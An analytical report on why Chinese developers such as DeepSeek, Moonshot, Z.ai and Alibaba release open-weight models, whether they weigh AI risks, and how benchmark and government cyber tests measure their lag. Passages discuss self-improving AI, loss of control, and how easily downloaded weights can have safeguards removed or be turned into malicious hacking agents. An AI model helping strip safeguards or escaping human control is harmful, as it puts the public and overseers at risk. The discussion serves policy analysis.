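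Li manages the API business and the coding subscription, so he is well placed to know how Z.ai makes money. But he may remember the decision as neater than it was, and he named contributing to research as the company's top priority. The timing still supports his account, because the government had encouraged open-source AI since 2017 but Z.ai changed course only after a competitor's success. Official enthusiasm for open models also grew after R1, so a political motive is still possible.

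### Which models the companies keep closed

If companies publish weights to make up for a lack of chips and customers, those with plenty of both should publish less. ByteDance fits this pattern. It keeps its Doubao models closed and already reaches a vast audience through its own apps. Li believes it also dominates the Chinese API market. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* says ByteDance publishes selected components but competes mainly on its products and their scale.

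Alibaba's interests are more mixed. Its cloud business can serve Qwen's users and sell them other services. Webster thinks this is the most likely reason Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Qwen 3.7 was closed too, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. The company was also under financial pressure. In May 2026 it reported its first operating loss since 2021, caused partly by its spending on AI, and it wanted models and related services to reach 10 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue by June, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026).

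Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports from January 2026 that Alibaba's technical team wanted to release weights in full, while management cared more about API revenue. Moonshot had a similar disagreement, according to an article in The Strategist. Its technicians said in May that the researchers favoured open models but the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed ones.

These disagreements are hard to reconcile with the view that commercial need drives open release, because in both companies the people most concerned with income wanted to close the models. Publishing weights may bring fame, recruits and later customers, but it can reduce sales now. A company short of chips loses less income this way, because it could not have made all of those sales anyway.

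Revenue-sharing licences are a compromise between the two sides. DeepSeek and Z.ai released V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT License, which requires no payment, but Moonshot and Alibaba attached conditions to Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen 3.8 model. *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses* (Park, 2026) reports that a business selling access to the Qwen model, or to an assistant built on it, has to negotiate a commercial agreement once its revenue passes $50 million. Universities and small startups still pay nothing, but a large cloud company that competes with Alibaba for customers has to give up part of its revenue.

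Park sees a deliberate strategy in which free models attract developers, who then pay for restricted ones once they grow. This could describe Alibaba, which also publishes a much smaller Qwen 3.8 model under a permissive licence. It does not describe the industry as a whole, because DeepSeek earns nothing when a company that started with V4-Flash later pays Alibaba for Qwen.

### What a stock listing changes

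Investors give the companies another reason to care about reputation. Z.ai was the first Chinese developer of language models to list on a stock market, according to AI Proem, and MiniMax has also listed. In March 2026, both companies' shares rose more than 20 percent in Hong Kong after Nvidia's chief executive praised OpenClaw, someone else's open-source program for running AI agents (Fortune, 2026). When share prices react so strongly to enthusiasm about AI, a widely admired model can make it cheaper for its developer to raise money.

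DeepSeek's plans have changed several times. Liang was reportedly so angry about the leaked transcript that he paused a new funding round and postponed a listing. By September, however, the company had hired Citic Securities and three other underwriters to prepare a Shanghai listing, according to *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026). Liang had already told investors that API sales alone could support a listed company if technical progress stopped. Moonshot was considering listings in both Hong Kong and Shanghai and aiming for about $2 billion in annualised revenue in 2026.

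A company that is about to go public has a good reason to publish an impressive model first. After it lists, shareholders may ask why it gives its best product away. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash after its listing, so it has not given in to any such pressure so far. If DeepSeek or Moonshot stops publishing its flagship model soon after going public, pressure from investors would be a more obvious explanation than a change in government policy.

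### How chips set release dates

The time needed to train a model is roughly

T = C / (N × r),

where C is the amount of computation the training requires, N is the number of chips and r is the useful work each chip does in a day. With half as many chips, the same training run takes twice as long. A company can also make the model smaller, which Liang said DeepSeek does: it trains the largest model that its chips allow.

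Changing to another kind of chip can also cause delays, because engineers have to rewrite software and find new faults. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed R1's successor after repeated technical problems while training on Huawei chips, and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek did not release its next full generation, V4, until April 2026. The Huawei problems may explain part of that wait, but the release came eight months after the report, and DeepSeek could also have been late for other reasons.

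The United States has since made chips harder to rent. Earlier export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the rule as part of a wider clampdown, in which American AI companies are also trying to stop distillation.

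Moonshot is especially exposed to losing overseas computing power because it rents its capacity and prefers overseas suppliers. People who spoke to Reuters for The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas access. The six-month figure must include intermediate versions, since Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026.

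The formula gives a rough idea of how many chips Moonshot would have to lose for the interval to grow from six months to 12. Suppose training takes three of the six months, and preparing data and testing take the other three. Training would then have to take nine months, which would happen if Moonshot lost two-thirds of its chips. If training takes nearly all of the six months, losing half of them would be enough. Either loss is plausible for a company that rents chips mainly abroad.

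Faisal (2026) reports in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and then hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but that the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters published the report, so it probably did not cause the initial delay. Later delays will also be hard to attribute to chips alone, because the barriers to distillation became stricter at about the same time.

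All these forecasts come from unnamed people. Chinese companies might exaggerate the damage to persuade Washington that the rule is unfair, but Moonshot is also trying to sell shares and would not want investors to expect slower releases. Faisal reports that Kimi K4 may not arrive until mid-2027, about a year after K3. If it appears in January 2027 instead, either Moonshot kept much of its overseas access or chips mattered less than the company thought.

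### Where companies and the state want different things

A release often serves both a company's commercial needs and national strategy. When Moonshot publishes K3 because it cannot serve every user, the government also gets a Chinese model that people can run all over the world. We cannot tell from such a release which motive mattered more, so cases in which the company and the state want different things are more useful evidence.

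One such case arises when a company expects to earn more from a closed model while officials praise open ones. ByteDance has kept Doubao closed, and Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max four months after Xi's speech. Officials seem willing to accept such decisions. The chair's statement from a government meeting at the Shanghai AI conference called open source important but also said governments should "respect enterprise's independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property. The Strategist takes this to mean that a company may close its models if its survival depends on it. The ByteDance and Alibaba decisions are good evidence that large companies follow their own interests when the state does not insist on openness.

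According to both Thompson and The Strategist, Xi's speech probably prompted the release of Qwen 3.8, which would mean that politics overrode revenue in this case. But Alibaba still asked other companies for a share of their income, as Moonshot had done, so commercial interests shaped the terms even if the speech influenced the decision to publish.

DeepSeek's purchases of Huawei chips are evidence against this view. According to the Financial Times report, officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use the chips, although Nvidia's were better suited to training. Liang told investors that the big internet companies needed Huawei chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He said it bought from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware. A company that cared only about speed and profit would probably have avoided the delay. But DeepSeek may benefit in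 the long run if Huawei becomes a reliable supplier that no foreign government can cut off.

Z.ai could soon provide a clearer test of this view. Its founder, Tang Jie, wrote in an internal memo that frontier AI should remain open to everyone, shortly after Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* notes that this put Tang at odds with his government. Z.ai needs open weights to reach American customers, and the proposed limits would not change that. If it stops publishing its best models abroad soon after officials impose the limits, the state will have driven the decision.

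## The views that developers overlook general AI risks or knowingly accept them

A shortage of chips and a need for customers can explain why Moonshot wants to publish a model, but not why it thinks publishing is safe enough. Developers may have overlooked the dangers of advanced AI or knowingly accepted them, and the difference affects what they are likely to do next. A developer that has overlooked a danger might change course once someone demonstrates it, while one that has accepted the danger would probably need a much bigger shock, or a legal ban.

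### The argument that developers overlook the dangers

In *On Kimi K3* (2026), written before Moonshot had released the model's weights, the American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the company's technical post covered test scores at length but "talks basically not at all about risks or mitigations". He saw no explicit safeguards against misuse and cited a user's report that there were none for biology. He also thought that safeguards would not help for long, because anyone with the weights could remove them. He had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek, which he thinks released R1 irrevocably as soon as it could, with an attitude of "what even is safety testing".

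A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so it has to consider misuse beforehand. Saying nothing about misuse at that point therefore matters more than it would for a closed model.

Critics also point to China's focus on applications. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, says China has increasingly prioritized putting AI to use since the release of R1. People who think of AI mainly as a tool for factories and offices may give little thought to the risk that a system escapes human control.

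Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI before joining OpenAI, gave a well-known version of the argument in July 2026. He was surprised that the Chinese state would let Moonshot publish a model as good as K3, and he put this down mostly to "strategic blindness/lack of AGI-pilledness". Someone who is AGI-pilled is convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at almost any mental task, is coming soon and will transform the world. Ball compared the Communist Party's outlook to that of Yann LeCun, a prominent researcher who doubts that today's language models will lead to AGI.

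But Ball was describing the government. He thought the companies published their models partly out of ideology and partly because they were behind and knew few people would pay for a second-best Chinese model. His remark is therefore poor evidence that developers are unaware of the risks. He also works for a company that competes with Moonshot, although Mowshowitz notes that Ball argued the same way before he took the job.

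Mowshowitz estimated a 10 percent chance that people would regret the release of K3 and a 2 percent chance that it would be a rather serious mistake. He called the release a calculated risk that he would have expected China's leaders to take. If a sharp critic puts the danger that low, Moonshot could have considered it carefully and still decided to release the model.

### What company leaders have said

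The founders of the leading Chinese companies do not seem to doubt that AGI is possible. Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors in May 2026 that the company builds each model primarily to help its own researchers develop the next one. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), he says that AI can speed up AI research and that he sees no ceiling to what larger language models can do. In the leaked transcript, he also describes a "singularity", at which a model can research and build its own successor, though he expects the process to be gradual.

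Many people who worry about loss of control consider self-improving AI especially dangerous because it could change faster than its developers can check it. Liang presented self-improving AI as the quickest route to his goal. The biggest risk he named was that his team might break up, and ChinaTalk observed that in four hours "the dangers of potential AGI never come up".

Liang was discussing whether open weights would cost DeepSeek business when he said he worried only about whether others could run its models. Because his answer was about competitors, it is little evidence of how he views misuse by terrorists, even though it sounds indifferent to misuse out of context.

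Yang Zhilin of Moonshot came closer to addressing the danger at AGI-Next, a conference that Tsinghua University and Z.ai held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he quoted a conversation with his company's chatbot about why people should keep developing AGI. The chatbot answered that stopping would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress.

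Yang's warning against giving in to fear shows that he knew other people were afraid, which is evidence that he hadn't overlooked the risk. It is also the nearest any of these leaders came to saying that the risk is worth taking. But the evidence is thin, because Yang was repeating a chatbot's words, and ChinaTalk only summarizes his talk and doesn't explain what there was to fear or how likely he thought it was.

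Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, told the same audience that machines should learn to criticise themselves and explain their own goals, and that they might one day be conscious. He expected computers' advantages in memory, programming and search to together amount to a kind of superintelligence. The published version of his speech contains no warning about any of this.

Tang did include restraints in a later plan for reaching AGI. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* lists the plan's four parts. One is to build security constraints that grow with a model's abilities, and another is "fully self training", in which AI systems create new knowledge by playing against one another. Tang evidently thinks more capable models need stronger controls, but he treats the controls as part of the route to AGI and not as a reason to slow down.

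It is less clear what Tang wants the constraints to prevent. As Webster points out, Mandarin generally uses one word for both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese speaker who promises it may mean protection from hackers, obedience to political rules or human control over the AI. Tang's plan also conflicts with his view that frontier AI should stay open to everyone, because people who download a model's weights can train away many of the constraints Z.ai puts into it.

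Speaking at the conference as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, Lin Junyang said that an AI agent working on its own for a long time would have to decide for itself what to do, and that he looked forward to AI directing robots in laboratories. He mostly talked about the people his models could help. A junior colleague had persuaded him to publish a very small model so that students without much computing power could finish their degrees, and users in Pakistan had asked for a model that understood Urdu. In the published version, Lin describes no severe dangers.

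When the speakers talked about risk, they meant the risk of failure. Yao Shunyu of Tencent complained that Chinese researchers preferred "safer problems", meaning ones they were confident of solving. Tang and Lin both welcomed a younger generation more willing to take risks.

In these speeches, the developers' leaders say they expect very powerful AI and mostly discuss its benefits. Ball's explanation for why the developers publish their models combines disbelief in AGI with a lack of worry about it, but only the lack of worry is plausible for these companies.

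### Concern among academics and officials

People who think the West underestimates Chinese caution can point to a great deal of concern in China, but little of it comes from the companies. In *Chinese AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Brian Tse of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI discusses national standards that cover catastrophic risks, including loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that China's most influential AI standards body expressed growing concern about loss of control and abuse of open-source models. They attribute these views to technical experts and policy advisers, so the views are weak evidence of what Liang or Yang believes.

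Several well-known scientists have gone further. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences on why safety should come first, under the motto "Better slow than sorry". In April 2026 the Tsinghua professors Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin joined foreign scientists in London for a meeting on AI-driven attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) summarises the participants' statement, in which they warned that within a year, groups with limited technical skill could carry out some cyber attacks that had previously required a state. Open weights could make this easier, because no company could cut off such a group's access.

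*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, from the newsletter logogram, describes three more scientists who are outspoken about safety: Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, who lead state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, and Zhang Bo, a professor at Tsinghua. At the 2026 World AI Conference, researchers connected with Fudan University released a report on the risks of superintelligence (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026). Cheung and Wang report that the legal scholar Huang Li wants a ban on publishing any model weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems.

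Officials have also expressed concern. Xi Jinping called for human control of AI in his Shanghai speech, although Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) judges that China's approach is as competitive as America's.

All this discussion makes it hard to believe that the founders have never come across the arguments. Tang is a professor at Tsinghua and convened the AGI-Next conference, where he and Lin both spoke. Zhang Bo gave the closing speech later that day and described the fear that AI might surpass people and become "a new kind of subject in its own right".

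But founders may have heard the scientists' arguments without accepting them, and they face a commercial risk that scientists such as Zeng do not. If Moonshot delayed a model by six months, it might lose many customers to DeepSeek or Alibaba.

### What silence and speeches can show

OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* says that Chinese AI founders tend to avoid the media and seldom explain their views in full. With so few interviews on record, it is not surprising that none is about loss of control.

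Liang was talking to investors, who asked about revenue, chips and technology, so even a founder who was privately worried would have had little reason to bring up catastrophe. Some remarks may also be missing from the published versions. Sinocism (2026) translated a text that a Chinese outlet had lightly edited, and ChinaTalk cut the AGI-Next discussion to half its original length.

Liang's silence is only weak evidence that he is unaware of the risk of losing control of AI, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a founder who worries about this risk would not mention it in 80 percent of investor meetings, and that one who had never thought about it would never mention it. If we initially considered the two equally likely, Liang's silence should raise our estimate that he is unaware from 50 percent to only about 56 percent.

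Liang's silence is stronger evidence if a worried founder would probably have mentioned the danger. He talked for almost four hours and described AI that builds its own successor, a natural moment to bring it up. If a worried founder would have stayed silent only half the time, the estimate rises to 67 percent. Even then, we can't tell from the silence whether an unworried founder has never considered the danger or has dismissed it.

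Public expressions of concern are weak evidence for a different reason, which is that developers lose little by making them. Now that Xi has called for control over AI, a company that needs officials' goodwill has good reason to promise safety whatever its founder thinks. Tang lost nothing by adding constraints to his plan. Bold statements can be just as unreliable. Yang, for example, was speaking to AI researchers who probably wanted to hear that progress would continue.

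A costly decision would be more convincing, such as keeping a model's weights private after a worrying test result while rivals published theirs.

### The case for knowing acceptance

A developer may understand the dangers and still have reasons to publish. In a July 2026 interview with Cheung and Wang, a senior machine learning engineer at Z.ai said that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models on a scale that could threaten China's national security, and that the one actor with enough, the United States, already has stronger models. The engineer concluded that publishing the weights changes little.

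This is good evidence that at least one senior person at Z.ai has thought about misuse. But the engineer thinks the danger from current models is small, so it does not show that the company accepts a serious danger.

Webster describes another argument, which depends on China being behind. He puts the leading open Chinese models roughly six months behind the leading American ones. Several Chinese experts told him that if AI produces an extraordinary danger, such as loss of control, the Americans will probably encounter it first. Chinese officials may therefore believe they have time to block the next open release. They could also learn from the American response and require a particular safeguard without ending open release.

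Webster attributes this reasoning to experts and, more tentatively, to officials. No company leader has made a comparable statement. Liang did tell investors that one advantage of being behind is having more time, but he meant time to find cleverer methods. A developer could still use the same argument to justify publishing now and promising to be careful later.

Competition gives developers another reason to release models despite the risks. If Moonshot had kept K3 closed, people who wanted a strong open model could have used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 or waited a few weeks for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Moonshot would have lost publicity and made the world only slightly safer. Every developer can reason this way, so all of them may release their models even if each would prefer that nobody did. This excuse is less convincing for the company with the strongest model. Mowshowitz expected K3 to be the most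 capable open model so far. If he was right, its release gave people capabilities they could not have downloaded elsewhere.

The benefits of publishing are also easier to see than the harms, because nobody can yet identify the victims of a future attack. Lin, for example, could name the students and Urdu speakers who wanted his models. A developer who compares known benefits with uncertain harms will often decide to publish, and may be right to do so while models are relatively weak.

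None of these leaders has said that a model is seriously dangerous and that the company will release it anyway. For now, their statements best fit the view that they know about the risks but do not think current models are dangerous enough to stop releasing them. Whether this view is reasonable depends largely on whether they could stop in time.

### Whether a follower can stop in time

The follower argument works only if

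D + A < L,

where L is the number of months by which Chinese open models trail American ones, D is the time between an American model acquiring a dangerous ability and people in China learning of the danger, and A is the time they then need to stop the next release. Suppose L is six months. If the danger becomes known after two months and officials act within one, they have three months to spare. If it becomes known after five months and they need two, a Chinese developer will already have published a model with the same ability.

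The argument therefore requires the lag to stay long, and it may not. Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was about six months behind, and at least four, and he thought the gap had shrunk. With a lag of four months, the favourable case above leaves only one month to spare. The pressure on developers also weakens the argument, because they are all trying to make L as small as possible.

The argument holds up well for Anthropic's model Mythos. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it said the model had found old weaknesses in widely used software and restricted access to it, so the danger became public almost as soon as the ability existed. Mowshowitz expected an open model to match Mythos by the end of the year, so Chinese developers had up to nine months' warning. Moonshot and Alibaba later said they had removed hacking data from their models' training, as we would expect if they took the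 warning seriously, although they may have had other reasons.

Other dangers could take much longer to become public. Mowshowitz quotes David Manheim, who thought K3 would very likely enable huge problems, but not quickly, because AI develops much faster than its users carry out their plans. If a group needs a year to prepare an attack with an American model, and Chinese models lag by six months, equally capable Chinese weights will have been available for six months before anyone sees the harm. An American company might also keep an alarming incident secret to protect its reputation or avoid regulation.

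A reader commenting on ChinaTalk suggests that the Chinese government's attitude may be "let it rip until the danger becomes concrete". The reader also says China may have no reliable way to recognise a dangerous hacking model before its release. In that case, officials would depend even more on warnings from abroad.

The argument also depends on American experience with closed models being a good guide to open ones. Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor how people use their models, refuse dangerous requests and ban customers, but nobody can do that for downloaded weights. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy wrote that turning K3 into a malicious coding agent would be trivial compared with getting around a closed model's safeguards. A Chinese developer could therefore be the first to release a dangerous ability without controls, even if an American company had built it earlier, and there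 would be no American example to learn from.

The Z.ai engineer's reasoning has similar gaps. Few people own the hardware to run a model like K3, which Webster suggests can cost millions of dollars at full capacity, but a criminal group can rent computing power by the hour. The amount it needs also depends on the crime. Attacking thousands of companies at once would take a lot, while getting advice on a pathogen might take only a few hundred answers.

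This reasoning is also in tension with the commercial case for open weights. Z.ai wants American companies to run its models without its API, but the easier the models are to run, the less the company can rely on computing costs to stop people from misusing them.

The engineer considered only threats to China's national security, but an attack could harm a hospital in another country without threatening China. American companies' stronger models also offer little protection against a group that can use those models only with safeguards.

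Webster gives the best reply to these objections. An attacker needs more than a model, since Anthropic used a skilled team and a great deal of computing power as well as Mythos to find the weaknesses. He is unsure whether any groups have the skill, resources and motive to attack China and lack only a better open model. If there are very few such groups, publishing K3 may have added little danger. But the number could grow as models take over more of the work that now requires experts.

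Even a prompt reaction might not be enough, because stopping the next release doesn't affect models that are already public. Cheung and Wang note that once people have modified and shared the weights, neither the developer nor the regulator can trace them. Users can also train a published model further or connect it to better tools, so it may become more dangerous after the developer has tested it.

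Mowshowitz expects the Chinese government to support open models for as long as it can and then impose severe restrictions, as it did with Covid. Unlike a lockdown, which can slow an epidemic that has already begun, a ban on new releases would not remove earlier models from servers around the world.

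## How capable Chinese models are when they are released

Whether Chinese developers can safely follow American ones depends partly on how far behind they are. Estimates of the gap in 2026 range from about one month to more than eight, mainly because researchers used different tests and converted scores into dates differently.

### How scores become months

To measure a capability lag, researchers usually give Chinese and American models the same tests and combine each model's results into one score. They then look for the date when the best American model reached the Chinese model's score. The lag is the time from that date to the Chinese model's release.

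The US government tests Chinese models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which combines results with a method from school exams. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A student who answers hard questions must be able, and a question that able students get wrong must be hard, so a computer can estimate both from the same results. The chance that a model solves a task is

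p = σ(θ − δ),

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time.

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It gave equal weight to cyber attacks, software engineering, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. On its ability scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten.

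DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1, which means GPT-5.5 solves the task about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI estimated how many months V4 Pro trailed American models by comparing it with older ones. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted one straight line to the scores of American models that had set a national record, and another to the scores of Chinese models that had done the same. The American line reached a given score roughly eight months before the Chinese line.

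Random error in the scores matters little here. OpenAI's models gained roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro was 28 points, equal to about two weeks of progress at that rate.

The matching rule can matter much more, because a Chinese model's score often falls between those of two American models. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on an Epoch AI index, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. The lag is eight months if an analyst counts from the release of GPT-5, and five if they count from the release of Gemini 3 Pro.

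All these figures measure the age of an American model at the same level. Matching the newest American model can take a Chinese developer longer. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, estimates both lags. It puts Kimi K3 about five months behind in July 2026, but forecasts that Chinese models will probably not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The forecast extends past trends, so faster or slower progress would change the date.

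### What government testers found

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 less than two months after V4 Pro came out. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The lag had apparently shrunk by two months, but part of that improvement may come from a change in CAISI's tests. The GLM-5.2 results do not include ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles on which V4 Pro had done badly.

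Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, but only for cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes two kinds of test. In one, models get five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. In the other, a model must attack a simulated company network, called a cyber range, on its own. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

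AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for open models released between January and September 2025. Both ends of the new range come from GLM-5.2, which was 4 months behind on the short tasks and 7 months behind on the simulated networks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and not among the best models at hacking. The 4 to 7 month range therefore applies to the best open model of the time, and a typical one was further behind.

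AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. But the tests are closer to a real attack, as Mowshowitz points out, so the longer lag deserves some weight when assessing the risk of misuse. Unlike real networks, however, AISI's had no defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

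UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports its scores but doesn't estimate its lag in months. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They were also able to run arbitrary code in about 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 did not do so in any.

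K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The agencies warned that K3's overall cyber score was very uncertain because it came from ExploitBench alone. ExploitBench scores are also not exactly the same each time. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21 percent.

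Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, caught up with Claude Mythos 5, an American model designed for restricted use. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two on three new simulated networks and concluded that the cyber gap had "broadly held". Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October.

This comparison rests on few attempts. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the easiest network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate between about 7 and 65 percent, so one model could be much better than the other. Neither completed the attack on the hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did, and it was already available when K3.1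 Pro was released.

| Chinese model | Test | American model at a similar level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, general | GPT-5, August 2025 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, general | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
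| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | nearly 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 to 5 months |

If Chinese officials rely on American experience for warning of dangerous hacking models, the relevant lags are those in cyber capability, which are mostly shorter than the lags in general capability. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than two weeks after launching it, which gave officials hardly any extra time.

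### Averages over time

Epoch AI also measured the lag for each day since 2023, by counting how long ago an American model had first surpassed the best Chinese model available that day. It treated scores within one point as equal. By the end of 2025, the lag had averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

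This average is longer than the lag on release day. Until a Chinese developer releases a model that beats the best Chinese one so far, the measured lag grows by one day every day. If L is the lag at release and I is the time until the next Chinese record, the average over that period is L + I/2. With a lag of five months at release and four months between records, the average is seven months. Chinese developers could therefore reduce the average by releasing smaller improvements more often, without learning to build strong models any sooner.

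Release timing also affects public opinion. Mowshowitz observes that China seems to fall further behind every day until a new Chinese model arrives, and then seems to catch up. In his view, R1 looked so impressive in January 2025 partly because DeepSeek released it just before a series of American models. A launch just before new American releases makes the gap look small, whether or not the developer planned the timing.

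Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones over the first five months of 2026. This is only an approximate comparison of Chinese and American models, based on the fact that most leading Chinese models were open and the leading American ones were closed. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was significantly better. Uncertain scores shorten the lag measured this way, because they make a significant difference harder to show. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months.

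Over the same five months, the gap averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to achieve. A model that is "four months behind" can therefore be further behind in ability than that suggests.

### Leaderboards and percentages

News reports often express the gap as a percentage, but that percentage depends heavily on how hard the test is. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than V4 Pro. On a task that V4 Pro solves 90 percent of the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will succeed 99 percent of the time, so the two look almost equal. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10 percent of the time, the formula predicts 61 percent for GPT-5.5.

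Stanford researchers reported a gap of only 2.7 percent on a leaderboard that ranks models by users' preferences. If the leading model has 1,500 points, that gap is about 40 points. On the usual scale for such leaderboards, users would then prefer the leader 56 percent of the time. The percentage gap means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce the gap to 1.6 percent without changing the expected votes. Users also tend to ask questions that many models answer well. Mowshowitz criticises Axios for announcing that China had erased America's lead on the basis of K3's strong result on a similar leaderboard.

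Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines about ten benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. According to scaling01's calculations, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on this index. On Epoch AI's index, the preliminary figure for Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

The two indexes measure different things. Tasks for agents and short programming problems made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's index estimates how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, and it includes difficult mathematics, where K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch AI's index is the better measure of general ability, though a company choosing a coding assistant may reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis index.

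Chinese models' lag can disappear on a narrow enough test. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max ranked first worldwide on the agent part of the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to 华尔街见闻's *Artificial Analysis榜单：阿里Qwen3.8Agentic能力得分全球第一*.

Results for the autumn models also need care because Artificial Analysis changed its index while the models were coming out. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives that model 55 points and fourth place on the older version. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the model beat GPT-6 Astra at launch. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, replaces several of the old tests, and by December K3.1 Pro had 46 to 47 points, 11 or 12 behind the leading closed models.

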